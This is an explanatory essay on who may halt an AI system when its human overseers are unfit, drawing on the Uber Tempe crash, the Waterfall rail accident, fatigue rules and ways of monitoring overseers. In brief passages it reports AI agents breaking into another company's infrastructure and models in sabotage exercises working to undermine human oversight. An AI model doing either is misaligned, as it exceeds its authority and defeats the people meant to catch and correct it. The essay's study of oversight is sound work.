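# Who may stop an AI system when the people overseeing it are unfit

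## What it means to stop an AI system because its overseer is unfit

Many AI systems have a human overseer who is supposed to notice when something goes wrong and step in, such as the safety driver in a self-driving test car or the doctor who checks what a diagnostic program proposes. Companies and regulators count that person as part of what makes the system safe. A system can therefore become dangerous without any change in its software, because the overseer has stopped watching, never knew what to watch for, or has no means of acting. It is often unclear who must then decide whether the system should keep running.

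### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV under computer control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Advanced Technologies Group of Uber, the ride-hailing company, was testing its own automated driving system in the car. A 44-year-old employee sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It does not assign legal blame.)

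The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and at each switch the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second in such cases, in case the alarm was false. During that second the system withheld braking and did not warn the driver, and the design relied on the driver to act. When the second ended, braking within the limits Uber had set could not prevent the collision, and Uber's design ruled out braking hard just to reduce the force of a collision. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

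The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put it for 34 per cent of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

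Uber had also removed safeguards that might have made up for the driver's failures. It disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variants of the pedestrian's path and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from the passenger seat, which let it put more cars on the road. A cabin camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever looked at this driver's footage. Supervisors knew that phones were a problem, since Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban between April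 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining nine.

Uber's test driver could have ended the test run at any moment by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob beside her. A supervisor who had watched her earlier trips could have taken her off the road. Uber could have suspended the programme. It introduced a procedure for any employee to request a suspension, but only after the crash. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, so no state official had examined Uber's plans for keeping its drivers attentive.

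Uber stopped testing in all its cities immediately after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing there. He wrote in a letter quoted by The Express Tribune that the police video of the crash raised "many questions about the ability of Uber to continue testing in Arizona". But the state didn't change its rules, and when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, any other company could still legally test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

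### A halt when nothing has gone wrong

The car had already driven that stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, on the first lap of its route. On that lap the driver looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing happened. At 45 mph, the speed limit there, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time.

Most rules for stopping machines would not have applied during those 26.5 seconds, because they respond to malfunctions and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A rule about the overseer would have applied, because the one person assigned to catch errors could not have caught one. A system may be stopped because it malfunctions or because the person who would catch a malfunction is unable to. In the second case, stopping it is justified, if at all, before any error appears.

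A hypothetical example shows why stopping an AI system because its overseer is unfit can be justified. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours and an attentive overseer catches nine out of ten, so one error gets through every 10,000 hours. If the overseer stops watching, one gets through every 1,000 hours. The risk is then ten times higher, and testing the system alone would not reveal the increase.

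In practice, an overseer's chance of missing an error can depend on how often the system makes one. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at detecting the failures of automated systems that seldom failed. Halving a system's error rate may therefore reduce uncaught errors by less than half, because the overseer becomes more likely to miss the errors that remain.

The more a system's safety depends on its overseer, the stronger the case for halting it when that person is unfit. If a system is so reliable that it hardly needs watching, halting it over a drowsy overseer seems to stop a safe machine for no gain. But a company that keeps the system running for that reason can't also count the overseer as a safeguard. Uber did count on its overseer, since its software was designed to leave the emergency to her.

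### Who is unfit, and in what way

An AI system's overseer is the person assigned to watch it and intervene in it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and assigns the overseers. The developer, which the EU AI Act calls the "provider", is the organisation that builds the system. In Tempe, Uber was both deployer and developer. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overseers from users with the example of a mental-health chatbot, where the patient who talks to it is the user and the staff who monitor the conversation for signs of danger are the overseers.

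The word "operator" is ambiguous because it is commonly used for several of these roles. In two neighbouring sentences of its summary, the NTSB says that Uber's group was operating the car and that a "female operator" was sitting in it. A rule that "the operator may halt the system" could therefore give that power to a corporation or to an individual employee.

A person or organisation is unfit, in the sense used here, when they cannot oversee the system effectively. The most familiar case is a capable person who is temporarily impaired. Ditz and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sterz and others, list self-control among the requirements of effective oversight, and give fatigue and intoxication as ways of losing it. An overseer acting under duress is also impaired, because they are carrying out someone else's decisions. In these cases a fit colleague can take over, and the system need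 not stay off for longer than the handover takes.

Other overseers could never have done the job. Ditz and colleagues also require what they call epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do, and causal power, meaning the ability to change what the system does. An untrained overseer lacks the knowledge, and one whose objections have no effect lacks the power. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems that include a human only as a formality, with no provision for that person's own judgment. Overload can leave even a trained and empowered overseer unable to do the job. A replacement would face the same impossible job, so the system should stay off until the deployer changes it.

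The organisation may also be unable to oversee what it runs. Manheim and Homewood note that overseeing an organisation includes making sure that its internal controls are well designed and working, and that the same holds for the AI systems it uses. Uber's group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez describes how some 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An organisation that does not yet know its system needs to be stopped cannot be the only one with the authority to stop it.

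The overseer in Tempe is hard to classify as fit or unfit. She had completed a three-week training course and had driven that route 73 times with the system in control. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and intoxication as factors, although nobody took a blood sample because a police specialist in recognising drug use had examined her at the scene and found no grounds for one. She would probably have passed a fitness check at the start of her shift. Her inattention was a reason to stop one car, but Uber's failure to look at its own footage was a reason to stop the fleet. Ducey directed his letter at the company, expressing doubts about its ability to go on testing.

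### Why capable overseers stop watching

Two well-known effects make lapses like hers likely. Vigilance decrement is the decline in attention of a person monitoring a process that seldom needs them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when it is wrong. The NTSB uses a related term, automation complacency, for inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically one that rarely fails. It cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who found complacency in people monitoring a simulated industrial system, and later evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The NTSB uses these studies to show the direction of the effect but does not give its size, and nobody could derive from them how many minutes it takes for an overseer to become unfit.

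In the Tempe crash, the operator's trust in the system may have mattered more than the monotony of the drive. Her phone account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so half an hour of dull driving cannot be what first drew her to the screen. Trust built up over earlier trips fits the timing better. She could still respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control within three seconds. But she failed to notice a hazard that the system had not announced. She may have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that all was well, which would be a form of automation bias.

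One trip by one person is weak evidence, and the NTSB describes her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency. The difference matters to anyone writing a rule, because shorter shifts may help against vigilance decrement but do little about an overseer who starts the shift already convinced the car can manage on its own.

People who check language models can behave similarly. Perez describes sabotage exercises in which models tried to undermine the human oversight meant to catch them, and succeeded as much because the evaluators grew inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful. He also mentions the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people override a machine that is right, so an overseer who intervenes too often can also be unfit.

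### Four questions for any rule about stopping

Perez argues that stopping a machine is a legal and institutional practice as much as a technical one, and that a rule for it has to specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, but in his reading it leaves most of these questions open.

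Perez developed the questions for machines that misbehave. He is wary of starting from human oversight because it "requires a human where the human is the weakest link", and he notes that some of the safest designs have the machine stop itself and only then call a person. That is a fair warning against adding overseers for show, but it does not help with systems already running that depend on an overseer. For those systems, his questions become harder to answer when the overseer is unfit.

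Switching off Uber's automated driving system handed the car to the driver, which doesn't help if the driver is the reason for switching it off. The car already had a better response for when it was about to leave its mapped area. It sounded an alert and, if nobody took the wheel, began to slow down gradually. Uber had not set it up to do the same when the driver was inattentive.

Only the overseer could stop the car within seconds. Everyone else with the authority to stop it was in an office and would have learned of her inattention later, if at all. Uber and Arizona acted only after someone died, although the cabin camera had been recording her throughout the trip.

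The remaining question is whose knowledge of the overseer's unfitness counts. In February 2018, a month before the crash, Uber sent supervisors a memo reminding them that drivers who felt fatigued should go home if necessary and would not be disciplined for it. Uber was giving weight to what drivers knew about their own tiredness. But a driver who is enjoying a television show has no reason to send herself home, and the previous autumn Uber had removed the colleague in the passenger seat who might have noticed.

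## What counts as unfit

Uber told its test drivers in its memo to go home if they felt fatigued, so each driver had to judge how tired was too tired. Removing someone else from overseeing a system requires a firmer standard that the overseer, a colleague and a supervisor would apply in roughly the same way. Researchers have described general conditions for effective oversight without setting thresholds, but regulators of aviation, nuclear power and shipping have set them, mostly for alcohol and tiredness.

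### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. An overseer is effective only if they can do this reliably, which requires that some action would avert the risk and that the overseer knows of both the risk and the action, can carry the action out, and wants to.

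An overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what comes of it. How much they need depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone checking a program that ranks university applicants may only need to disregard the ranking and report the fault. An overseer has no causal power if the stop button is broken, if their workplace ignores their decisions by default, or if they review an AI agent's actions with a "reject" button that works only after the agent has sent the payment.

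Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system and the effects of stepping in. It doesn't require perfect knowledge, but a reviewer who can't read the programming language a coding agent writes in lacks epistemic access, no matter how alert they are.

Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Fatigue, intoxication or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander.

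An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due. The extreme failure is sabotage, as when a racist who oversees a university admissions program overrides its high rankings of people of colour. Conflicts of duty are probably more common. A recruiter told to invite only the best candidates may also have to check the hiring program for unfairness, and the two tasks can conflict. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to prevent ill intent, but suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

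Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they treat it as something that helps a person meet the conditions. A training certificate is therefore only indirect evidence that an overseer meets them on a given night.

The first three conditions are also their definition of moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks one of them is not morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm, and a deployer who appoints such a person has nobody in the post who can answer for it. An overseer who turns up drunk can still be blamed for the earlier decision to drink. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone-oversight experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

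The driver in Tempe had causal power because she could brake, but it is hard to say whether looking at her phone was a failure of self-control or of intentions. Sterz and colleagues find the same difficulty with "learned carelessness", the neglect that can develop when nothing goes wrong for a long time, and accept that it could be either. A supervisor shouldn't have to decide which it was before acting. It is easier to apply a standard based on visible behavior, such as looking away from the road for longer than a set number of seconds.

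Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough in a given setting, so whoever writes the rule has to decide.

### The numbers other industries use

The US alcohol rule for pilots combines several tests. *§ 91.17 Alcohol or drugs*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), bars anyone from acting as a crew member within eight hours of drinking, with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04 grams per decilitre or more, while "under the influence" at any concentration, or while using a drug that affects their faculties in a way contrary to safety. The concentration limit makes the rule easy to enforce, and the "under the influence" clause covers someone who is visibly unsteady at 0.03.

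US rules for testing transport workers also set a lower band. A result between 0.02 and 0.039 is not a violation, but the employer must still take the worker off duty until they test below 0.02 or eight hours have passed. This approach seems worth copying for AI overseers, since a supervisor may act sooner if removing someone doesn't mean accusing them of a violation.

No breath test can detect tiredness, so regulators limit working hours. The limits below for passenger-airline pilots flying without relief crew come from the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* and *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations*. Those for safety-critical staff at US nuclear plants come from the eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*. Those for seafarers come from the STCW, the international convention on training and watchkeeping at sea.

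| | Airline pilots | Nuclear plant staff | Seafarers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest duty | 9 to 14 hours, depending on start time and number of flights | 16 hours in any 24 | 14 hours in any 24 |
| Minimum rest | 10 hours before duty | 10 hours between shifts, or 8 at some schedule changes | 10 hours in any 24, in at most two parts, one of at least 6 hours |
| Most work in seven days | 60 hours of flight duty | 72 hours | 91 hours (77 hours of rest) |

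The pilots' limit depends heavily on when they start work. A crew that starts between 7 a.m. and noon and makes one or two flights may be on duty for 14 hours. A crew that starts between midnight and 4 a.m. may be on duty for nine. A company that watches its AI system around the clock in equal 12-hour shifts doesn't adjust for the time of day.

Limits also apply over longer periods. Pilots may not exceed 190 hours of flight duty in 28 days. Nuclear plants must either guarantee each worker a minimum number of days off or limit them to an average of 54 hours a week, measured over up to six weeks. During the first 60 days of an outage, plants may waive these limits for most staff working on it, but different minimums for days off then apply.

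The highest weekly cap is about 50% above the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the pilots' cap counts only flight duty. But sailors are unlikely to need so much less rest than reactor operators. The limits probably reflect staffing as well as biology, since a ship in mid-ocean can't call in a relief crew. Earlier guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, capped work at 24 hours in any 48, whereas the present rule allows 26. An AI deployer that adopts one of these limits would be adopting a compromise made for another industry.

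The best-known evidence for treating tiredness like drunkenness is Dawson and Reid's *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997). Dawson and Reid kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and, on another occasion, gave the same people alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached about 0.10 per cent. After 17 hours awake, participants did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did at 0.05 per cent, and after 24 hours about as badly as at 0.10. Williamson and Feyer (2000) found similar results after 17 to 19 hours awake in 39 people, most of them transport workers, using a wider set of tests.

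A nuclear worker who gets up at 5 a.m. and works the permitted 16 hours from 6 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by the end of the shift. Dawson and Reid's figures imply that the worker is then more impaired than a pilot at the legal alcohol limit. The comparison is rough because it rests on group averages and laboratory tasks, and neither experiment involved supervising an AI system. Still, it gives some reason to limit overseers' shifts to well below 16 hours.

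Limits on hours also show only whether a person had time to sleep. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, confirms in a legal interpretation that airlines must give pilots 10 consecutive hours of rest before duty. That rest must include an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. Under the same rule, which the pilots' union ALPA reproduces, pilots who won't get those eight hours must tell the airline and may not report for duty. At nuclear plants, a worker who was up all night with a sick child can declare themselves fatigued without fear of reprisal, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. The advocacy group traces this provision to cases in which plants had made tired people work or fired them for refusing.

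To exceed the limits, a plant needs a waiver. Someone must assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and the plant must record its reasons. Many AI overseers work far from any supervisor, so it matters whether an assessor could do this by video. Two NRC proposals would expand remote fitness assessments, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

These limits all concern self-control. None would have kept the Tempe driver out of the car, since the NTSB ruled out fatigue and intoxication as factors. They also don't measure whether an overseer understands the system or has any power over it.

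### When the work is too much for anyone

Even a rested, well-trained overseer can have more to check than time allows. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, plus enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which includes how often one can intervene.

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 300 actions an hour and an overseer must approve each one. That leaves 12 seconds per action. If a proper check takes 60 seconds, an hour's actions need 300 minutes of checking, which is full-time work for five people. A single overseer could check 60 of them, and the other 240 would have to wait. After an eight-hour shift 1,920 actions would be waiting, or 32 hours of checking. In general:

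overseers needed = actions per hour × seconds per check ÷ 3,600

Five overseers are too few, because nobody checks for 60 minutes in every hour. If each overseer checks for 45 minutes, the company needs seven. Actions also arrive unevenly, and if all five overseers are always busy, they can't clear the backlog after a burst. Splitting the work can also make harm harder to spot, because an agent can do harm through steps that each look harmless, and five people who each see a fifth of the steps may miss the pattern.

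The company could instead reduce the overseers' workload. Sterz and colleagues discuss software that selects which outputs a person should review. In one design, the program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds one answer, the system goes ahead alone, and if it holds several, a person picks. With a filter that sent one action in five to a person, the company in the example would need only one overseer, who would have no time for breaks. But the other four actions would go ahead without a human check, so the company would have to know how often the filter lets a dangerous one through.

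The example also assumes that a sound check takes 60 seconds. If 12 seconds were enough, one overseer could just about cope, so a deployer has to measure how long checks take before it can say whether anyone is overloaded. It can then work out the number of actions per overseer above which the overseers count as unfit, although nothing is wrong with any of them. The arithmetic can't show whether people use their 60 seconds well.

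### Whether fit people can do the job at all

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that even a sober, rested and unhurried overseer can do what the law requires. He collected 41 documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion over the result, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

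An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having someone approve the system's outputs without checking them. Green argues against the other two by citing research on how people use their discretion. Police officers in London who were checking a live facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from the scores of risk-assessment programs, but typically to detain people whom the program would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

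Green thinks the task itself makes oversight difficult. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make bad tools look acceptable and shift the blame onto junior staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

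Green would presume that human oversight of an algorithm doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify in writing why it should be used for that kind of decision at all, and produce experimental evidence that people can oversee it. It would run the experiments first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who would use the tool, and it would keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan before the algorithm was adopted. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. He found no existing policy that required tests of people and algorithm together before deployment.

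Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed. They cite cases in which people caught a machine's errors. They also cite the design described above, in which a person chooses from a short set of answers, because it improved joint accuracy on certain tasks. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he accepts that asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's answer can help. It is therefore too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms. But this evidence is consistent with the weaker claim that nobody should assume they can, and Green's remedy depends only on that claim.

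Green defines oversight as human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction, and much of his evidence concerns risk scores and similar advice. A safety driver or a person watching a running agent has a different job and may do better or worse at it.

A harder problem is whether an agency can supply the proof Green's remedy requires. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see only procedure, such as whether someone holds the post and has been trained, which is a poor guide to ability, and that ability decays precisely when the system is good. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and his paper is mainly a formal model of liability contracts. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. But that experiment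 measured ability directly, much as Green proposes. Bauer's point about decay is more serious, because it means that evidence from before the launch goes out of date. Green's continued monitoring would have to matter more than the initial report.

Part of Green's case is that some uses of AI, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even with perfect overseers, so no standard of fitness can address that objection.

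### When the whole organisation is unfit

Chin and colleagues apply their account of control to groups as well as individuals, so it can help judge a deployer. The organisation needs people who notice trouble, people who know what to do about it, a way to act in time, and enough staff to keep this going.

Staffing is the easiest to check. In earlier guidance, the NRC told nuclear plants to employ enough people to cover their shifts without heavy routine overtime, with a 40-hour week as the aim. Under the current eCFR text, plants must review their staffing every year, looking at who averaged more than 54 hours a week, who received more than one waiver and who needed a fatigue assessment. A plant that depends on waivers has too few people, even if each waiver was reasonable. The rule requires plants to record and correct problems, but it sets no number of waivers at which a plant becomes unfit.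 An AI deployer could similarly log the hours when its system ran with too few overseers for the workload, and decide beforehand how many such hours it will tolerate.

Overseers need the right mix of skills as well as enough skill. Ditz and colleagues describe a medical system in which one person monitors the technical functions in aggregate while doctors judge individual outputs. Without the technical monitor, the doctors might catch a wrong diagnosis but miss a fault that slightly skews hundreds of them. If nobody on a shift can do one of these two jobs, the hospital is unfit to oversee the system during that shift.

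Monitoring coverage is the share of the system's running time when a fit person is watching something that would reveal an error. Recordings don't count until somebody watches them, so Uber's cabin camera added almost nothing to monitoring coverage.

Incident response has to stop a system before it does serious damage. A deployer can add up the time needed to notice a fault, reach someone with authority and stop the system, then compare the total with the time the system needs to do that damage. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion, which is far too slow for a system that can break into another company's network, however skilled the investigators were.

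The organisation holds most of these facts and has an interest in interpreting them favourably. Nuclear plants currently report to the regulator each year on how they manage staff fatigue. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed ending these reports as an unnecessary burden. The regulator would lose a routine way of noticing that a plant's staff are overtired.

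## How to find out in time that an overseer is unfit

An annual fatigue report may show that a nuclear plant overworks its staff, but it comes too late to take a tired person off tonight's shift. A deployer can find out sooner that an overseer is unfit by asking its overseers, relying on their colleagues, testing people at random, monitoring their eyes or responses, or planting errors to see who catches them. In a railway accident in Australia, several safeguards of this kind failed within about a minute.

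### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve near Waterfall, New South Wales, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. A state Special Commission of Inquiry under Peter McInerney concluded that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest (NSW State Archives, *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*). The train had a "deadman" system meant to stop it if the driver collapsed, but the weight of his legs kept the pedal in position.

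The system applied the emergency brakes unless the driver either held a foot pedal in its middle position or kept a handle twisted. For the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, investigators had three police volunteers of the driver's build act unconscious in a simulator. They found that a person weighing more than 110 kg could hold the pedal in place with the weight of their legs alone, and the driver weighed about 118 kg. The force needed to work the pedal, measured on six trains, helps explain this result. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but holding it there took only 39 to 54.

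The railway had known of the weakness for 14 years. An instructor reported in November 1988 that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer said it couldn't reproduce the effect, but conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver over 115 kg. Letters and risk assessments followed, but nobody corrected the fault. Drivers tested the system every day and engineers checked it every 90 days, and it worked properly when investigators tested it after the crash. The routine checks confirmed that the pedal responded to a foot, but nobody checked whether it would respond to an unconscious driver. Some drivers had also been bypassing the system on purpose, apparently by wedging a flagstick against the pedal, and investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled.

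A thorough medical examination might have kept the driver off the train. The Ministry's investigators thought it highly probable that a properly trained doctor would have ordered further tests based on his weight, age, blood fats and medical history, after which the driver should have lost his certificate until the risk was under control.

The railway also counted on the guard, a second crew member who could apply the emergency brakes. He had roughly 70 seconds between the driver applying full power and the train overturning. But he knew the driver to be cautious, and speeding was common on that stretch, where at least 37 per cent of trains had exceeded the limit that January. Nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train. By the time he realised something was wrong, when the train failed to brake at the usual place, it was too late to prevent the accident.

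Some other trains in the state had a vigilance device, which warns a driver who has done nothing for a while and then brakes if the driver still doesn't respond. An analysis for the inquiry concluded that the kind used on one of those fleets would have prevented the accident. The Ministry's investigators cautioned that on other stretches of track a train might overturn before such a device finished its warnings.

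McInerney recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. Independence matters because a second pedal with the same flaw would have added no protection. According to *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), from Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, the government supported the recommendation in principle and replied that nearly all of the main operator's passenger trains already had these defences. McInerney also recommended automatic train protection, which can slow a speeding train whatever state the driver is in. ONRSR's *Report No 40 Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Incident* (2020) records that this recommendation was still open in March 2020.

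### Asking the overseer

Self-declaration can work before a shift starts, and it may be the only way to learn that someone was up all night. But it works only for impairments that people notice in themselves and are willing to admit. A driver in cardiac arrest can't report it, and people who check an AI system's work badly often don't know they are doing it badly.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the researchers had planted a defect in the agent's code that passed the automatic checks. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 usable cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, but their confidence barely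 changed. The less experienced programmers caught fewer defects but were no less confident.

Overseers can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new display of the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

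A better question to ask overseers may be how thoroughly they checked. Sixteen of Dissanayake's participants caught one defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the task where they had caught the defect. Some of that difference may be hindsight, since finding a defect makes a person feel thorough. The ratings were also of little use for comparing participants with each other. Still, a deployer could reasonably ask overseers at the end of a shift whether they had checked less carefully than usual, and have someone recheck the work of those who say yes.

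### Colleagues and random tests

A colleague in the same room can notice slurred speech, closed eyes or phone use within seconds, without equipment. This failed at Waterfall, where the guard was in another part of the train, had got used to the speed, and was probably very tired himself. Two people who work the same nights and trust the same machine are likely to lapse at the same time. Some junior guards were also reluctant to challenge a driver about anything, and drivers generally expected a guard to call them before using the brakes. So a deployer that relies on colleagues has to tell them what to look for and what they may do about it.

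Random testing suits alcohol and drugs, which a sample can reveal. It is better at finding a habit than a single lapse. Suppose a company tests each overseer on one shift in 20, chosen at random. Someone who comes to work drunk once has a 95 per cent chance of not being tested that day. Someone who drinks before every shift will first be tested, on average, on their 20th shift, and has about a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 shifts untested. Random tests may still deter people from drinking, but the public can't rely on them for protection on a given night.

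### Monitoring eyes and responses

Continuous monitoring is the only one of these methods that can reliably act within seconds, and it detects gross failures well. In Tempe, an alarm set to sound after the driver looked down for five seconds would have gone off on the first lap, well before the crash.

Someone who looks at the right screen without thinking about what it shows is much harder to detect. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. Across the whole group, people who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often than those who missed it. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, that pattern disappeared on one measure and reversed on another. No heart or breathing measure distinguished fixed defects from missed ones.

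How participants spent their time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although repairing a defect itself takes time. They also weren't typing for 62 per cent of the time on the successful tasks, compared with 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because they were reading. A monitor that used a lack of typing as a sign of absence would have flagged the better overseers.

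Requiring more activity wouldn't help either. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but in 23 cases the checking stayed generic, such as running the supplied example again. Making an overseer press a button every minute shows only that they are awake, though that is worth knowing.

False alarms also accumulate when a device keeps testing throughout a shift. Suppose a camera checks once a minute whether an overseer is alert, and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of 1,000. An eight-hour shift contains 480 checks. If the errors are independent, about 38 per cent of shifts in which the overseer stays alert will include at least one false alarm. A supplier that quotes an error rate should therefore have to state whether it applies per check, per hour or per shift.

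### What an alarm proves

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the condition it tests for is rare. If the overseer is unfit in 10 of 1,000 shifts, a test that catches 90 per cent of unfit overseers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will produce about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Fit | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
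| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 59 alarms, about 15 per cent, are correct. If the company disciplined everyone the test flagged, it would punish five or six fit people for each unfit one, and its overseers would have good reason to defeat the device.

An overseer who sets off an alarm is about 15 times as likely to be unfit as an average one, so an alarm is a good reason for someone else to take over while a supervisor finds out what is wrong. At ten minutes each, checking 59 alarms would take supervisors about ten hours per 1,000 shifts. US transport employers already take workers off duty without blaming them when an alcohol reading falls just below the level that counts as a violation.

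A second test that is as accurate as the first and errs independently will confirm about eight of the nine true alarms and only two or three of the false ones, so roughly three-quarters of the confirmed alarms will be right. It will also miss one of the nine unfit overseers, so a company that sends people back to work after they pass the second test should keep monitoring them. In practice, two tests often share a weakness. Glasses that confuse one camera will probably confuse another, so a short conversation with a supervisor may be a better second test than another camera.

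The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common unfitness is. If 10 per cent of overseers on a night shift were unfit, the same test would produce 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be right. To judge how likely an alarm is to be right, a company needs to know the test's accuracy and have at least a rough estimate of what share of its overseers are unfit at that hour.

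### Planting errors

Airports have long had to keep screeners alert for threats that almost never appear. Many use software that projects recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives onto the images of real passengers' bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes. Many countries require it. A screener who spots a fake threat learns immediately that it was fake, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

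An AI deployer could do the same by slipping a wrong diagnosis or an unauthorised payment into the work its overseers review. If an overseer approved the planted case, the software would have to withdraw it before it caused harm. Unlike a camera, this method measures whether the overseer catches errors, which is what a deployer most wants to know.

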